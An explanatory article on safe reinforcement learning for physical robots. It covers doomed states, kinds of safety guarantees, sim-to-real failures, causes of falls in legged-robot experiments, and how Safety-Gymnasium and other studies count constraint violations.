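# Safe reinforcement learning on physical robots: where unsafe states arise and why safety checks can fail

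## What does it mean for a robot to learn safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves at a task by trial and error. An engineer defines a score for good results rather than programming the movements, and as the machine tries different actions, an algorithm changes its behaviour so that high scores become more frequent. Robots have learned parkour, drone racing and object handling this way. Some trials go badly, and a bad trial on a physical robot can break a joint or injure a person. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with these risks.

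Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a mark on a table. Perhaps fifty times a second, a computer reads the *state*, which consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the block. It then outputs an *action*, which is a command to each motor. After the arm moves, which changes the state, the algorithm receives a *reward*, a number that is higher the closer the block is to the mark. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. One attempt at the task, from reset to end, is an *episode*. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward, and the arm attempts the task again.

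This only works if the arm sometimes takes actions whose results are uncertain, which is called *exploration*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions. The computer draws an action from the distribution, so the arm pushes a little harder or softer than last time and the algorithm can compare the results. At the start of training, the draws are close to random. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe the resulting dilemma between acting on the data the robot already has and taking worse, possibly unsafe actions to learn more about how it moves.

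A *constraint* is a condition that the state must satisfy. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues write it as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and k is a function that the engineer supplies (*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, 2024). For the arm, k could be the height of the table minus the height of the hand, which is negative when the hand is above the table, or a joint's angle minus the joint's mechanical limit. Most robots have many constraints. A state that breaks at least one of them is *unsafe*, and the states that satisfy all of them make up the *safe set*.

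### A cart and a wall

A cart rolls straight toward a wall that it must not touch. Its state is its distance x from the wall and its speed v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate of at most a. In the notation above, k(s) = ε − x, where ε is a margin small enough to ignore in the arithmetic, so the cart is unsafe at distance 0.

A collision can become unavoidable before the cart touches the wall. Under full braking, the cart takes v/a seconds to stop and travels v²/(2a) metres. At v = 1 m/s and a = 2.5 m/s², that is 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres. If the cart is 0.1 metres from the wall at the same speed, it still satisfies its constraint because it isn't touching the wall. But full braking only slows it to about 0.7 m/s before it hits, a little over a tenth of a second later. This is a *doomed state*, meaning that it violates no constraint yet but no available action can prevent a later violation.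 At 1 m/s, the cart is doomed whenever it is less than 0.2 metres from the wall.

The size of the region in which a collision is inevitable depends heavily on speed. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, and notes that stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The cart needs 0.8 metres to stop from 2 m/s but only 0.05 metres from 0.5 m/s.

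An *invariant set* is a set of states that the robot can stay in indefinitely if it is suitably controlled. For the cart, it contains every state in which x is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2a). A cart in this set that brakes fully stays in it, because its stopping distance falls by a centimetre for every centimetre it travels. The safe set is not invariant, since it includes states from which the cart can no longer stop in time. A safety check that tests only the present distance will therefore pass the cart at 0.1 metres, even though it can no longer stop in time.

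In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, where a check needs to predict no further ahead than the time the car takes to stop completely. For the cart, that is 0.4 seconds, or twenty time steps at fifty commands a second. They assume that an engineer can list the unsafe states but not the doomed ones, because the doomed ones depend on how the machine moves. For example, an engineer who knows where the wall is can tell which states are unsafe, but must also know how well the brakes work to tell which are doomed.

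The cart is unusually easy because one formula covers all its doomed states. A robot that moves in two dimensions can swerve around a small obstacle, so its direction matters too. LaValle also describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with complicated corridors. The aeroplane may be doomed everywhere inside the cave, and also at points outside where it can no longer avoid the entrance. He knows of no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state is doomed, and the kind of motion planners he discusses do not compute the doomed region at all. Later researchers have tried to learn the region's boundary from data. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) do this in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, but acknowledge that their guarantee no longer holds when the learned estimate is inaccurate.

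Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues call doomed states "irrecoverable", while *Inevitable collision states*, a paper on motion planning, calls them "inevitable collision states". The meaning of "safe" also varies. Sue and colleagues use it only for states from which the robot can avoid failure indefinitely. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls those states "viable" and uses "safe" for every state that the user has not marked as unsafe. The cart at 0.1 metres is safe only in the second sense.

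### On average, with a stated probability, or at every step

The statement that a robot "satisfies its constraint" can stand for three promises of very different strength.

The weakest is that the constraint holds on average. Charge the cart a cost of 1 for every time step it spends against the wall, add up the cost over an episode, and require that the mean over many episodes stay below a limit. This is the usual condition in a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the standard formal model in the field. A Markov decision process is the loop of state, action and reward described above for the arm, with the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The CMDP adds one or more costs:

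maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, uₜ)] over policies π, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, uₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c the cost, u the action and d the limit. E is the mean over the episodes that the policy π produces, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later time steps less weight. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to the fact that the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, which lets algorithms handle the two together. The discount is worth watching. With γ = 0.99, a collision at time step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total. (Liu and colleagues use the name CMDP for a problem whose constraints apply at every time step, so the name alone does not settle which promise someone is making.)

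A stronger guarantee is that the constraint holds with a stated probability, for example that the cart never touches the wall in at least 95% of episodes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is not equivalent to a limit on average cost. Suppose one policy touches the wall for one time step in each of 100 episodes, while another touches it for 100 time steps in a single episode and never in the other 99. Without discounting, both have an average cost of 1 per episode, but the first breaks the constraint in every episode and the second in only 1% of them.

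Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe state in an episode is never larger than the expected number of unsafe time steps, so a limit on the average also limits the probability. For example, a limit of 0.05 unsafe time steps per episode on average guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have no unsafe states. But it also rules out the policy that had 99 episodes without an unsafe state, because that policy's average is twenty times the limit.

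It also matters whether the probability of staying safe applies to each time step or to the whole episode. Brunke and colleagues use a per-step probability to define their middle level of safety, while Mestres and colleagues use a probability over the whole episode. If time steps were independent, a cart that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step would break its constraint in about 63% of episodes lasting 1,000 steps, or twenty seconds at fifty commands a second. Time steps aren't independent in reality, so the true figure could be much lower, but the per-step probability alone can't rule out a higher one.

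The strongest safety guarantee is that k(s) ≤ 0 at every time step. Brunke and colleagues rank it highest on their scale. Their lowest level, safety that a method "encourages", includes limits on expected cost as well as penalties. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), the strongest guarantee requires an accurate model of the robot and tends to make its behaviour overcautious. The review recommends it where a single violation would be catastrophic, and considers softer constraints adequate for exploration in simulation or for violations the robot can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

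### During training, in simulation, on the machine

Each of these promises can apply while the robot is still learning, when the finished policy runs in a simulator, or when a policy runs on the physical robot. Evidence that a promise holds in one of these cases is weak evidence that it holds in the others.

A safety guarantee for the finished policy may not cover exploration. *SafeAdapt* (2026), for instance, defines a policy as safe if it selects safe actions when run greedily, meaning that the robot always takes the policy's preferred action. This definition is sensible for a robot that has stopped learning, but it doesn't cover the thousands of earlier episodes in which the robot sampled its actions at random.

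*Safe exploration* means keeping the robot safe throughout learning. A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, and the robot has to try out each one to collect data for the next. Liu and colleagues require every state in every episode under every one of these policies to satisfy k(s) ≤ 0. This includes the first policy, which the robot runs before it has learned anything, so safety has to come from something other than learning. The usual source is prior knowledge of how the robot moves and where its limits are. A shield, which permits only actions that a model shows to be safe, and a barrier filter, which changes a continuous command as little as it can to keep the robot safe, both rely on such knowledge.

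Other guarantees about training are weaker. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy satisfies its constraint, then with high probability no later policy in a run of updates exceeds the constraint by more than a small amount. This amount shrinks as the algorithm collects more episodes per update, down to a minimum set by the bias in its estimates. The result improves on CMDP methods that are safe only at the end of training, but the constraint can itself be a limit on the probability of an unsafe event. Suppose it allows a collision in 5% of episodes, and training takes 200 updates of 1,000 episodes each. Then every policy can satisfy the constraint while the robot collides 10,000 times during training.

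In a simulator, 10,000 collisions do no physical damage, which is a large part of why most learned robots are trained there. The computer can also reset the robot after each collision and run many copies at once. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then transferred them without further training to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet some of the assumptions behind their proofs. The proofs therefore apply to training under idealised conditions, and the hardware results are separate evidence about how those two machines behaved in those trials.

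A policy can fail when transferred to a physical robot because of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between the simulator and the robot that changes how the policy behaves. Suppose the simulated cart brakes at 2.5 m/s² and its policy has learned to start braking 0.21 metres from the wall when travelling at 1 m/s. In simulation, it always stops with a centimetre to spare. The real wheels slip a little, so the real cart brakes at only 2.0 m/s² and needs 0.25 metres to stop. By the time it starts braking, it can no longer avoid the wall, and it hits it at 0.4 m/s. Real robots differ from simulators in many other ways. Brunke and colleagues mention payloads of unknown mass distribution and noisy sensors, and Liu and colleagues mention worn actuators and unexpected conditions in the surroundings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys where these gaps come from and how to reduce them.

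Engineers can make the simulator more faithful, which Liu and colleagues describe as extensive work that gets hard for complex systems, or they can let the robot keep learning after the transfer. *Fine-tuning on hardware* means taking a policy learned in simulation and training it further with data from the real robot. This can correct for the slipping wheels, but it also means exploring where collisions have consequences. Liu and colleagues consider the usual CMDP methods unsuitable here, because they often break constraints before converging on a safe policy. The severity of this problem depends partly on whether the learner has a model of the cart. If it does, it can measure the real brakes in the middle of the room, far from any wall. Thomas and colleagues observe that algorithms without a model typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them.

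## Where do unsafe states arise when a robot learns?

### Random actions and changing policies

A robot that learns from scratch begins by moving at random. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot to walk without any practice in simulation. For about the first minute, the robot received 1,000 random commands. The main protection was a limit on each joint's target, which had to lie within 0.2 or 0.4 radians (about 11 or 23 degrees) of a default pose.

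After this first phase, most algorithms add noise to the policy's preferred action. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by four researchers on a robotics news site, warns that such noise can break constraints, often causing a major system failure. The A1 has twelve joints and receives 20 commands a second, so the computer draws 240 noise values a second. If the noise were Gaussian, a draw would land more than three standard deviations from the policy's choice about every 1.5 seconds. Most of these outliers are harmless because the joint is far from its limits when they occur.

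Exploration noise is more dangerous when the policy already needs the motors' full force. Without it, the cart from the previous section, braking fully from 1 m/s at 0.21 metres from the wall, stops with a centimetre to spare. Noise can only weaken this braking, because the motors are already at their limit. If it lowers the average braking from 2.5 to 2.3 m/s², the cart needs almost 0.22 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s.

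The policy also changes during training. Smith and colleagues updated theirs between commands, so the robot used up to 19,000 slightly different policies in twenty minutes. A single neural network chooses the action in every state, so an adjustment that improves the robot's behaviour in one posture can change it in postures the robot hasn't visited recently. The algorithm also bases each adjustment on a small, noisy sample of trials.

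In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) measured how much updates can damage a gait that already works. They trained policies for a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, in a simulator, deliberately left them fragile, and then continued training all of the network's weights under different physics. Without any safety mechanism, the robot fell, collided or exceeded a joint limit an average of 14.25 times per run while trotting and 69 times while jumping. The paper doesn't state whether these failures happened on the robot or in a second simulator, but it describes hardware trials only for jumping, so at least the trotting figure is probably simulated.

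Daneshmand and colleagues then added a filter that handed control to a recovery policy when the robot tilted too far, which reduced the averages to 7.5 and 17.5 (17.5 is from the paper's table; its text gives 27). Keeping the filter, they next froze the original network and trained only a small correction to each layer, which meant training under 1% as many parameters. The averages fell to 0 and 2. This suggests that unrestricted changes to the policy caused many of the failures, although the two versions also used different learning rates.

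### Rewards that pull the robot towards the edge

Sometimes the robot reaches an unsafe state because the reward is highest there. In early trials, Smith and colleagues rewarded the A1 robot for its forward speed, measured relative to its own body. When the robot tipped onto its nose, "forward" pointed at the floor, so falling quickly onto its head earned a high reward, and it learned to dive. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only the part of the velocity parallel to the ground.

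*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes "diving forward" as a common cause of falls for a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors.

A sensible reward can also lead the robot close to breaking a constraint. Liu and colleagues use a robot arm that plays air hockey and must hit the puck towards the opponent's goal. One natural constraint is that the arm's mallet must not hit the edge of the table. If the puck comes to rest beside that edge, the arm can earn its reward only by moving the mallet to within a few millimetres of a collision, where an error that would be trivial in the middle of the table breaks the constraint.

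The cart has the same problem if it is rewarded for reaching the wall quickly. Its best policy is to drive at full speed and brake at the last possible moment, which puts it exactly on the boundary of its invariant set. Whenever a constraint reduces the reward the robot can get, the best policy that satisfies the constraint has no margin. Better optimisation brings the robot closer to the boundary, unless the engineer builds a margin into the constraint.

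### Contact, moving obstacles and resets

Legged robots can move their bodies only by pushing against the ground, and the forces change abruptly when a foot lands early, slips or catches on something. A tiny difference in the command can therefore decide whether the robot stays up. The physical Minitaur commonly failed by tilting too far or getting its front legs underneath its body. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a companion report on the same experiment, notes that a person would have to reset the robot in such cases.

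The surface a robot trains on also matters. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a Minitaur robot training on rubber doormats got its feet stuck in the crevices. It eventually learned to shake its leg free.

When a robot falls, the landing usually causes the damage. *SafeFall* (2025) assumes that humanoid robots will fall and tries to limit that damage. While a Unitree G1 humanoid walks normally, a predictor checks for states from which the robot can't recover, without interfering with the walking policy. Once the robot is doomed to fall, it can still control how it lands, which affects how severe the safety violation is.

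Moving people and objects make doomed states harder to locate. At 1 m/s, the cart needs 0.2 metres and 0.4 seconds to stop in front of a wall. If a person walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, they cover 0.56 metres in that time, so the cart has to start braking when they are at least 0.76 metres away. Even then, they may walk into the cart after it stops.

A robot that checks its constraints one step at a time can become trapped even though no individual step looked dangerous. Robohub's article gives the example of an animal hunted by several predators, which can dodge each one at every time step and still end up surrounded. According to the article, the method it presents can't prevent this.

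The robot also has to return to a starting position after each episode. A simulator does this instantly, but a physical robot may have fallen over in a corner. Ha and colleagues report that each reset after a fall took more than 12 seconds, longer than an entire attempt at walking. Their robot also got tangled in its own cables until they hung the cables from a rod above it. If a person resets the robot, they have to reach into its workspace repeatedly.

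In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds up a humanoid learning to walk on a treadmill, but gives way when the humanoid moves horizontally. If the humanoid's torso pitches too far, or a force sensor detects a strong horizontal pull, the system stops the trial and the arm lifts the humanoid back into position. The arm also sinks 2 centimetres every 50,000 time steps, so that by the end of training the humanoid carries almost all of its own weight.

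### Transfer, wear and faulty sensors

The previous section showed how slipping wheels could cause a policy that was safe in simulation to fail. Mismatches between simulation and reality can also be less obvious. Smith and colleagues chose their settings in simulation, including the A1's default pose, but switched to a pose with the knees bent further because it led to fewer failures on the real robot.

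Sensor errors can lead to unsafe states even if the policy and the motors work perfectly. Suppose the cart's distance sensor reads 2 centimetres too far. The cart should brake 0.21 metres from the wall, but it brakes at 0.19 and hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s. Real sensors have similar errors. To train the A1 outdoors, Smith and colleagues had to rely on an onboard speed estimate that was systematically too low, although the robot still learned to walk. The Minitaur researchers left the robot's heading out of the policy's inputs because the measurement drifted quickly.

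Learning also wears out the robot. Random exploration produces jerky commands, which Ha and colleagues smoothed with a filter to protect the motors. But Smith and colleagues found in simulation that a similar filter made learning less efficient. They suggest this is because the filter makes the effect of a command depend on earlier commands, while the algorithm assumes it depends only on the current state.

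### Falls and interventions on real robots

Researchers have counted different things, so it is hard to say how dangerous learning on physical robots is. The 2018 Minitaur experiment is the closest to an unprotected baseline. The robot learned to walk in about two hours and 400 episodes, with soft motor settings and reward penalties for bad postures but no safety layer. Ha and colleagues report that a single training run of this system required hundreds of human interventions. The original paper lists the system's dependence on manual resets and its lack of a safety layer among the most critical remaining problems.

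Ha and colleagues then trained the same type of robot with a constraint on how far its torso could tilt. The constraint shaped what the policy learned, but nothing could block a dangerous command before it reached the motors. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), by contrast, a separate safety policy could take over during training. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports the number of falls by a two-legged research robot, apparently while it was running finished policies.

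| Experiment | Protection | Duration | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, flat ground (*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*) | Reward penalties, soft motor settings | About 2 hours | Hundreds of interventions |
| Minitaur, flat ground (Ha and colleagues) | Tilt constraint in training | 1.5 hours per run | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets in three runs |
| Minitaur, mattress and doormats (Ha and colleagues) | Tilt constraint in training | 5.5 and 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 manual resets |
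| A1, five surfaces (Smith and colleagues) | Limited joint range, trial ends at 30 degrees of tilt | About 20 minutes per run | Falls occurred, no total given |
| Energy-efficient gait, then narrow "catwalk" gait (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*) | Safety policy | 45 and 29 minutes | No falls |
| Balancing on two legs (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*) | Safety policy | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 falls |
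| Berkeley Humanoid, varied terrain (*Berkeley Humanoid*) | Light, sturdy hardware | Not given | 38 falls, 2 hardware failures |

Most of the drop from hundreds of interventions to nearly none may have a cause other than improved safety. Ha and colleagues trained the robot to walk both forwards and backwards, and always chose the direction that led back to the middle of the training area, so people no longer had to carry it back. The robot could also stand up on its own after a fall, so a run with zero manual resets may still have contained many falls. The effect of the tilt constraint is clearer in their simulations, where the robot fell about 40 times during training with the constraint and over 100 times without it. They didn't repeat that comparison on the real robot.

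Falls and damage are also only loosely related. The Berkeley robot fell 38 times, on surfaces that included concrete, and the only failures came from loose screws and glue. The researchers usually had it running again within 3 to 5 seconds. A heavier robot might not survive similar falls, and the 2018 Minitaur paper describes the missing safety layer as the obstacle to learning on bigger machines.

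More recent experiments tend to protect the robot from the start. *Robot Trains Robot* used its supporting arm, and Daneshmand and colleagues used the safety filter in both of the methods they compared for training the real Go2 to jump. This is sensible, but these experiments therefore don't show how often an unprotected robot would have fallen.

### Unsafe actions when a safe one is available

A fully trained policy may enter unsafe states even when safe alternatives exist. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021), a paper on shields that learn their own model of the world, says that many leading algorithms do this. It cites *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021), whose evidence comes from video games, not robots.

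Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari games, such as "don't lose a life" or "don't let the gun overheat". They tested seven trained agents, each from 30 different starting points, and counted a rule as satisfied only if the agent never broke it. The agents satisfied the rule in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule. Twenty-four of the rules were broken by every agent, and only 4 were satisfied by all seven.

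These totals exaggerate the problem, because some rules were extremely demanding. One treated every throw in a bowling game that wasn't a strike as unsafe. The better evidence comes from rules that Giacobbe and colleagues call "shallow", where a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before the violation. At that point the agent was not yet doomed, in the sense used for the cart. In the game Assault, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often. All seven agents let it overheat, even though holding fire one frame earlier is always enough to prevent this.

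The researchers then added a shield that tried out possible actions a few steps ahead in the game's emulator and blocked the ones that led to a violation. Looking three steps ahead was enough to stop the agents from breaking any of the rules the researchers considered simple, without retraining. Safe actions were therefore available, but the agents hadn't learned to take them. Exploration can't explain these violations, because the agents had finished learning and no longer acted at random.

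The reward probably explains these violations. Agents that scored higher also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69. But the shielded agents scored only marginally higher than the unshielded ones, so training gave agents little reason to avoid the violations. The same could easily happen to a robot whose reward doesn't account for things like how hard it bumps into a door frame. The Atari results don't show how often this happens on robots, because Atari games have at most 18 possible actions and an emulator that can test each one in advance, while a physical robot can't undo a bad move.

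### What changes as the policy improves

Some dangers fade with practice, and the riskiest period may come in the middle of training, when the robot moves forcefully enough to fall over but cannot yet balance well. The A1 mostly shuffled at first, and after five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily. After ten minutes it was taking large steps but could not keep its balance. After fifteen minutes it settled into a more cautious walk.

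Exploration noise usually shrinks too, but it may not disappear. The algorithm in the 2018 Minitaur experiment enforces a minimum average *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices, so the robot keeps exploring for as long as it learns. The policy can act more predictably in states where precision matters, as long as it stays random enough in others.

The Atari results suggest that training is likely to remove unsafe states that keep a robot from earning reward. Of the four rules that every agent followed, three were necessary for scoring even a tenth of a human's score. A walking robot that falls stops earning reward, so it has a strong incentive to stay upright. It has no such incentive to avoid wearing out a gearbox, and wear accumulates however good the policy becomes.

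According to *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), no existing approach fully prevents a humanoid from losing its balance. As robots improve, researchers also give them harder tasks. The 2022 safety policy prevented every fall in the two gaits, but the robot still fell sometimes when it had to balance on two legs.

Other dangers grow because the policy improves. A cart that learns to drive at 2 m/s instead of 1 needs four times the distance to stop, and hits a wall with four times the energy if it doesn't brake. During a sensor delay of a tenth of a second, it travels 20 centimetres rather than 10. Ha and colleagues had a similar problem with their Minitaur robot. At first it could barely move, so it stayed near the middle of the training area without help. Once it could walk well, it could cross the boundary within a single episode, so they had to end episodes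 early whenever it was close to the edge and still heading outwards.

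## How are unsafe states detected and counted?

### What each sensor misses

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can detect violations by checking directly whether k(s) ≤ 0. A physical robot has to estimate its state from sensors, and every sensor misses some information.

A *joint encoder* measures the angle of a joint. Nearly every robot arm has joint encoders, so a program can compare their readings with the joint limits. It can also combine the angles with the lengths of the arm's segments to calculate where the hand is, which is called *forward kinematics*. An error in a joint's angle causes a larger position error farther from that joint. If the hand is 0.8 metres from the shoulder and the shoulder encoder is off by 0.1 degrees, the calculated hand position is off by about 1.4 millimetres. Encoders can't detect a box that someone has left in the way,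 or a part of the robot that moves without a motor.

In the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, a 2023 competition, teams programmed a seven-jointed Kuka robot arm to play air hockey. The mallet hung on an unpowered joint, so it could flip over while the encoder readings stayed normal. In *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) describe combining forward kinematics with *motion capture*, in which cameras track the position of objects, to check whether the mallet had flipped, was pressing too far into the table or had hit the table's edge.

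Motion capture needs a specially equipped room, and it loses an object when something blocks the cameras' view. Its measurements are also slightly out of date by the time the robot acts on them. On the physical air hockey robots, gathering an observation, computing a command and executing it took about 40 milliseconds, in which time a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 4 centimetres.

Force sensors detect contact directly, but only after it has begun, and a sensor at the wrist doesn't register a blow to the elbow. They also measure forces from ordinary movement. A 1 kg tool accelerating at 10 m/s² exerts 10 newtons on the wrist, so the threshold must be above 10 newtons to avoid stopping the robot during normal fast movements, and the sensor then misses gentler contacts.

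A program can detect danger before contact by calculating the distance between geometric models of the robot and the objects around it. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis by Chen and Nan (2026), does this in three simulated tasks. For one arm, a physics engine finds the closest points between the robot and the obstacle. For another, the thesis uses only the distance from the tip of the tool to a wall, which on its own would miss a collision with the elbow. Either calculation fails if an object isn't in the model or has moved since someone measured its position.

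Distance alone also can't tell whether the robot is approaching the obstacle. Chen and Nan therefore trained a neural network to predict danger from features such as distance and approach speed. A competent robot rarely collides, so they collected training data from robots that behaved in several ways, including some that sought out collisions. Part of the danger score for each recorded moment depends on what happened next:

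risk(t) = Σ λᵏ e(sₜ₊ₖ) / Σ λᵏ, with both sums running from k = 0 to H − 1

Here e is 1 if the robot is within a warning distance of an obstacle and 0 otherwise, H is the number of steps considered, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. If H is 6, λ is 0.9, and the robot is within the warning distance in only the third, fourth and fifth steps, the risk is about 0.47, even though the robot is still outside that distance at time t.

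A learned predictor can therefore raise the alarm in a doomed state that a check of the current distance would classify as safe. But it may not recognise a danger that was missing from its training data. False alarms are also a problem, because the predictor runs at every time step. At fifty steps a second, a false alarm in 0.1% of steps means one every 20 seconds on average. Requiring a higher predicted risk before raising the alarm reduces false alarms, but it also makes the predictor miss more real dangers.

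### From a measurement to a violation

A measurement counts as a violation when it crosses a chosen threshold. In Chen and Nan's reaching task, a simulated arm counts as colliding when it is 20 millimetres or less from an obstacle, so it can violate its constraint without touching anything.

Results are hard to interpret if this definition shifts. The thesis reports that a safety layer reduced the arm's collision rate from 70% of episodes to 0%, and that the smallest distance to an obstacle in each episode rose from an average of 3.9 millimetres to 13.2 millimetres. But an average of 13.2 millimetres means that at least one episode came within 20 millimetres of an obstacle, which should count as a collision. The collision rate and the distances were probably calculated using different definitions of collision or of distance.

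A program can also miss unsafe states if it checks the threshold too rarely. The air hockey simulator updates its physics 1,000 times a second, but the robot receives only 50 commands a second. A check that ran once per command would test one state in twenty and could miss a contact shorter than 20 milliseconds.

### Five counts of the same log

Suppose two robot arms, A and B, must keep their hands at least 50 millimetres from a wall. Each completes five episodes of 500 time steps, while an accurate motion capture system records every violation. Both arms have a safety layer that can change or refuse the policy's commands, and a log records how often it does so. The numbers are invented. "Excess" is how far the hand was past the limit at each violating step.

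| Episode | A: violating steps | A: excess | A: interventions | B: violating steps | B: excess | B: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 10 mm | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 2 | 8 mm | 9 |
| 3 | 60 | 2 mm | 1 | 0 | – | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 30 mm | 11 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 12 mm | 8 |

The safer robot depends on what we count:

| Count | A | B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
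| Violating steps | 60 | 5 | B |
| Violating episodes | 1 | 4 | A |
| Summed cost (excess added up over all steps) | 120 | 68 | B |
| Largest violation | 2 mm | 30 mm | A |
| Interventions | 3 | 55 | A |

The right way to count violations depends on their consequences. If the wall is hot, the time the hand spends near it matters, so B does better. If the wall is made of glass, B's 30-millimetre violation is the most worrying event in the log. If somebody has to stop and inspect the robot after every episode with a violation, A causes a quarter of the work.

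Summed cost takes account of both duration and severity, but the result depends on how they are weighted against each other. Here, A's sixty violations of 2 millimetres add up to more than B's total. If we square each excess before adding, the totals become 240 for A and 1,272 for B, and the ranking reverses.

Intervention counts are the hardest to interpret. B's 55 interventions could be due to a policy that often chooses unsafe actions or a safety layer that intervenes unnecessarily. A had only 3, but in episode 3 its safety layer intervened just once while the hand was too close for 60 steps. A sensor that overestimates distance by 2 millimetres would produce this pattern.

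Interventions also vary in size, which a single total does not show. Chen and Nan's safety layer can adjust a command slightly or hand control to a separate recovery policy. On the physical air hockey robots, the layer made small corrections to keep the mallet at table height, but after a flip it lifted the mallet and returned the arm to its starting position.

The choice of count also makes a large difference in actual experiments. In one of Chen and Nan's tasks, a simulated arm has to move an object past a wall. Their safety layer cut the share of time steps in collision about fiftyfold, from 26.8% to 0.5%. It cut the number of episodes with a collision only about sevenfold, from 141 out of 150 to 20, so 13% of episodes still had a collision.

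A robot that does nothing gets a good result on all of these counts. One entry in the air hockey competition received no penalty points but never scored a goal in the hitting task. Chen and Nan therefore also count the episodes in which the robot completed its task without colliding.

### How Safety-Gymnasium assigns costs

Many papers on safe reinforcement learning report a total cost from simulation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of simulated tasks for this purpose, based on OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym. Each task is a constrained Markov decision process in which costs add up over the episode.

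In the Goal task, a robot travels to a series of targets while avoiding *hazards*, which are circular areas on the floor, and *vases*, which stand for fragile objects. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, an episode lasts 1,000 time steps. Level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, which the robot can hit without adding to the cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and hitting a vase adds to the cost.

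Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page gives the cost of a hazard as a constant times (r − d), where r is the hazard's radius and d is the robot's distance from its centre. With a constant of 1 and a radius of 0.2 metres, the cost per step is 0.05 when the robot is 5 centimetres inside the edge and 0.2 when it is at the centre. Other costs do not vary with severity. In the Circle task, a robot that crosses the boundary wall incurs a cost of 1, however fast it is moving.

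Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page lists separate costs for touching a vase, displacing it and making it move faster than a threshold. Level 2 of the Goal task leaves out the displacement cost by default, but a robot that knocks a vase over can still incur two costs, one for touching it and one for its speed.

In another group of tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step in which it exceeds a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed the robot reached when a standard algorithm trained it for a million time steps. It has no connection to physical danger. The limits also changed between versions of the software. The simulated humanoid's limit fell from about 2.35 to 1.41, so a speed of 2, which counted as safe in the old version, is unsafe in the new one. The one-legged hopper's limit rose from 0.37 to 0.74.

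Ji and colleagues also include a simulated hand whose finger joint can turn 20 degrees to either side. Each time step spent beyond 10 degrees adds a cost of 1, so the cost is the same at 11 degrees as at the joint's 20-degree limit.

Ji and colleagues judge whether an algorithm is safe by comparing its average cost per episode with a limit of 25. *Safe CoR* (2024), which uses the earlier Safety Gym, sets a threshold of 0.025 for the Goal task. If that is a rate per time step, it equals the same limit over an episode of 1,000 steps. The behaviour this limit allows depends on whether every positive cost is turned into 1. The original Safety Gym does this by default, which allows 25 violating steps per episode. Under the hazard formula above, the robot could spend 125 steps at the centre of a hazard before reaching 25.

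Ji and colleagues report costs as multiples of the limit, so any value up to 1 counts as compliance. In the level 1 Goal task with the simplest robot, one constrained algorithm scored 0.91, or a cost of about 23 per episode, while a standard algorithm with no constraint scored 1.93, or about 48. The constrained algorithm therefore complied with roughly half the violations of one that ignores safety. If each violating step had a cost of 1, robots A and B from the invented log would average 12 and 1 per episode, so both would comply.

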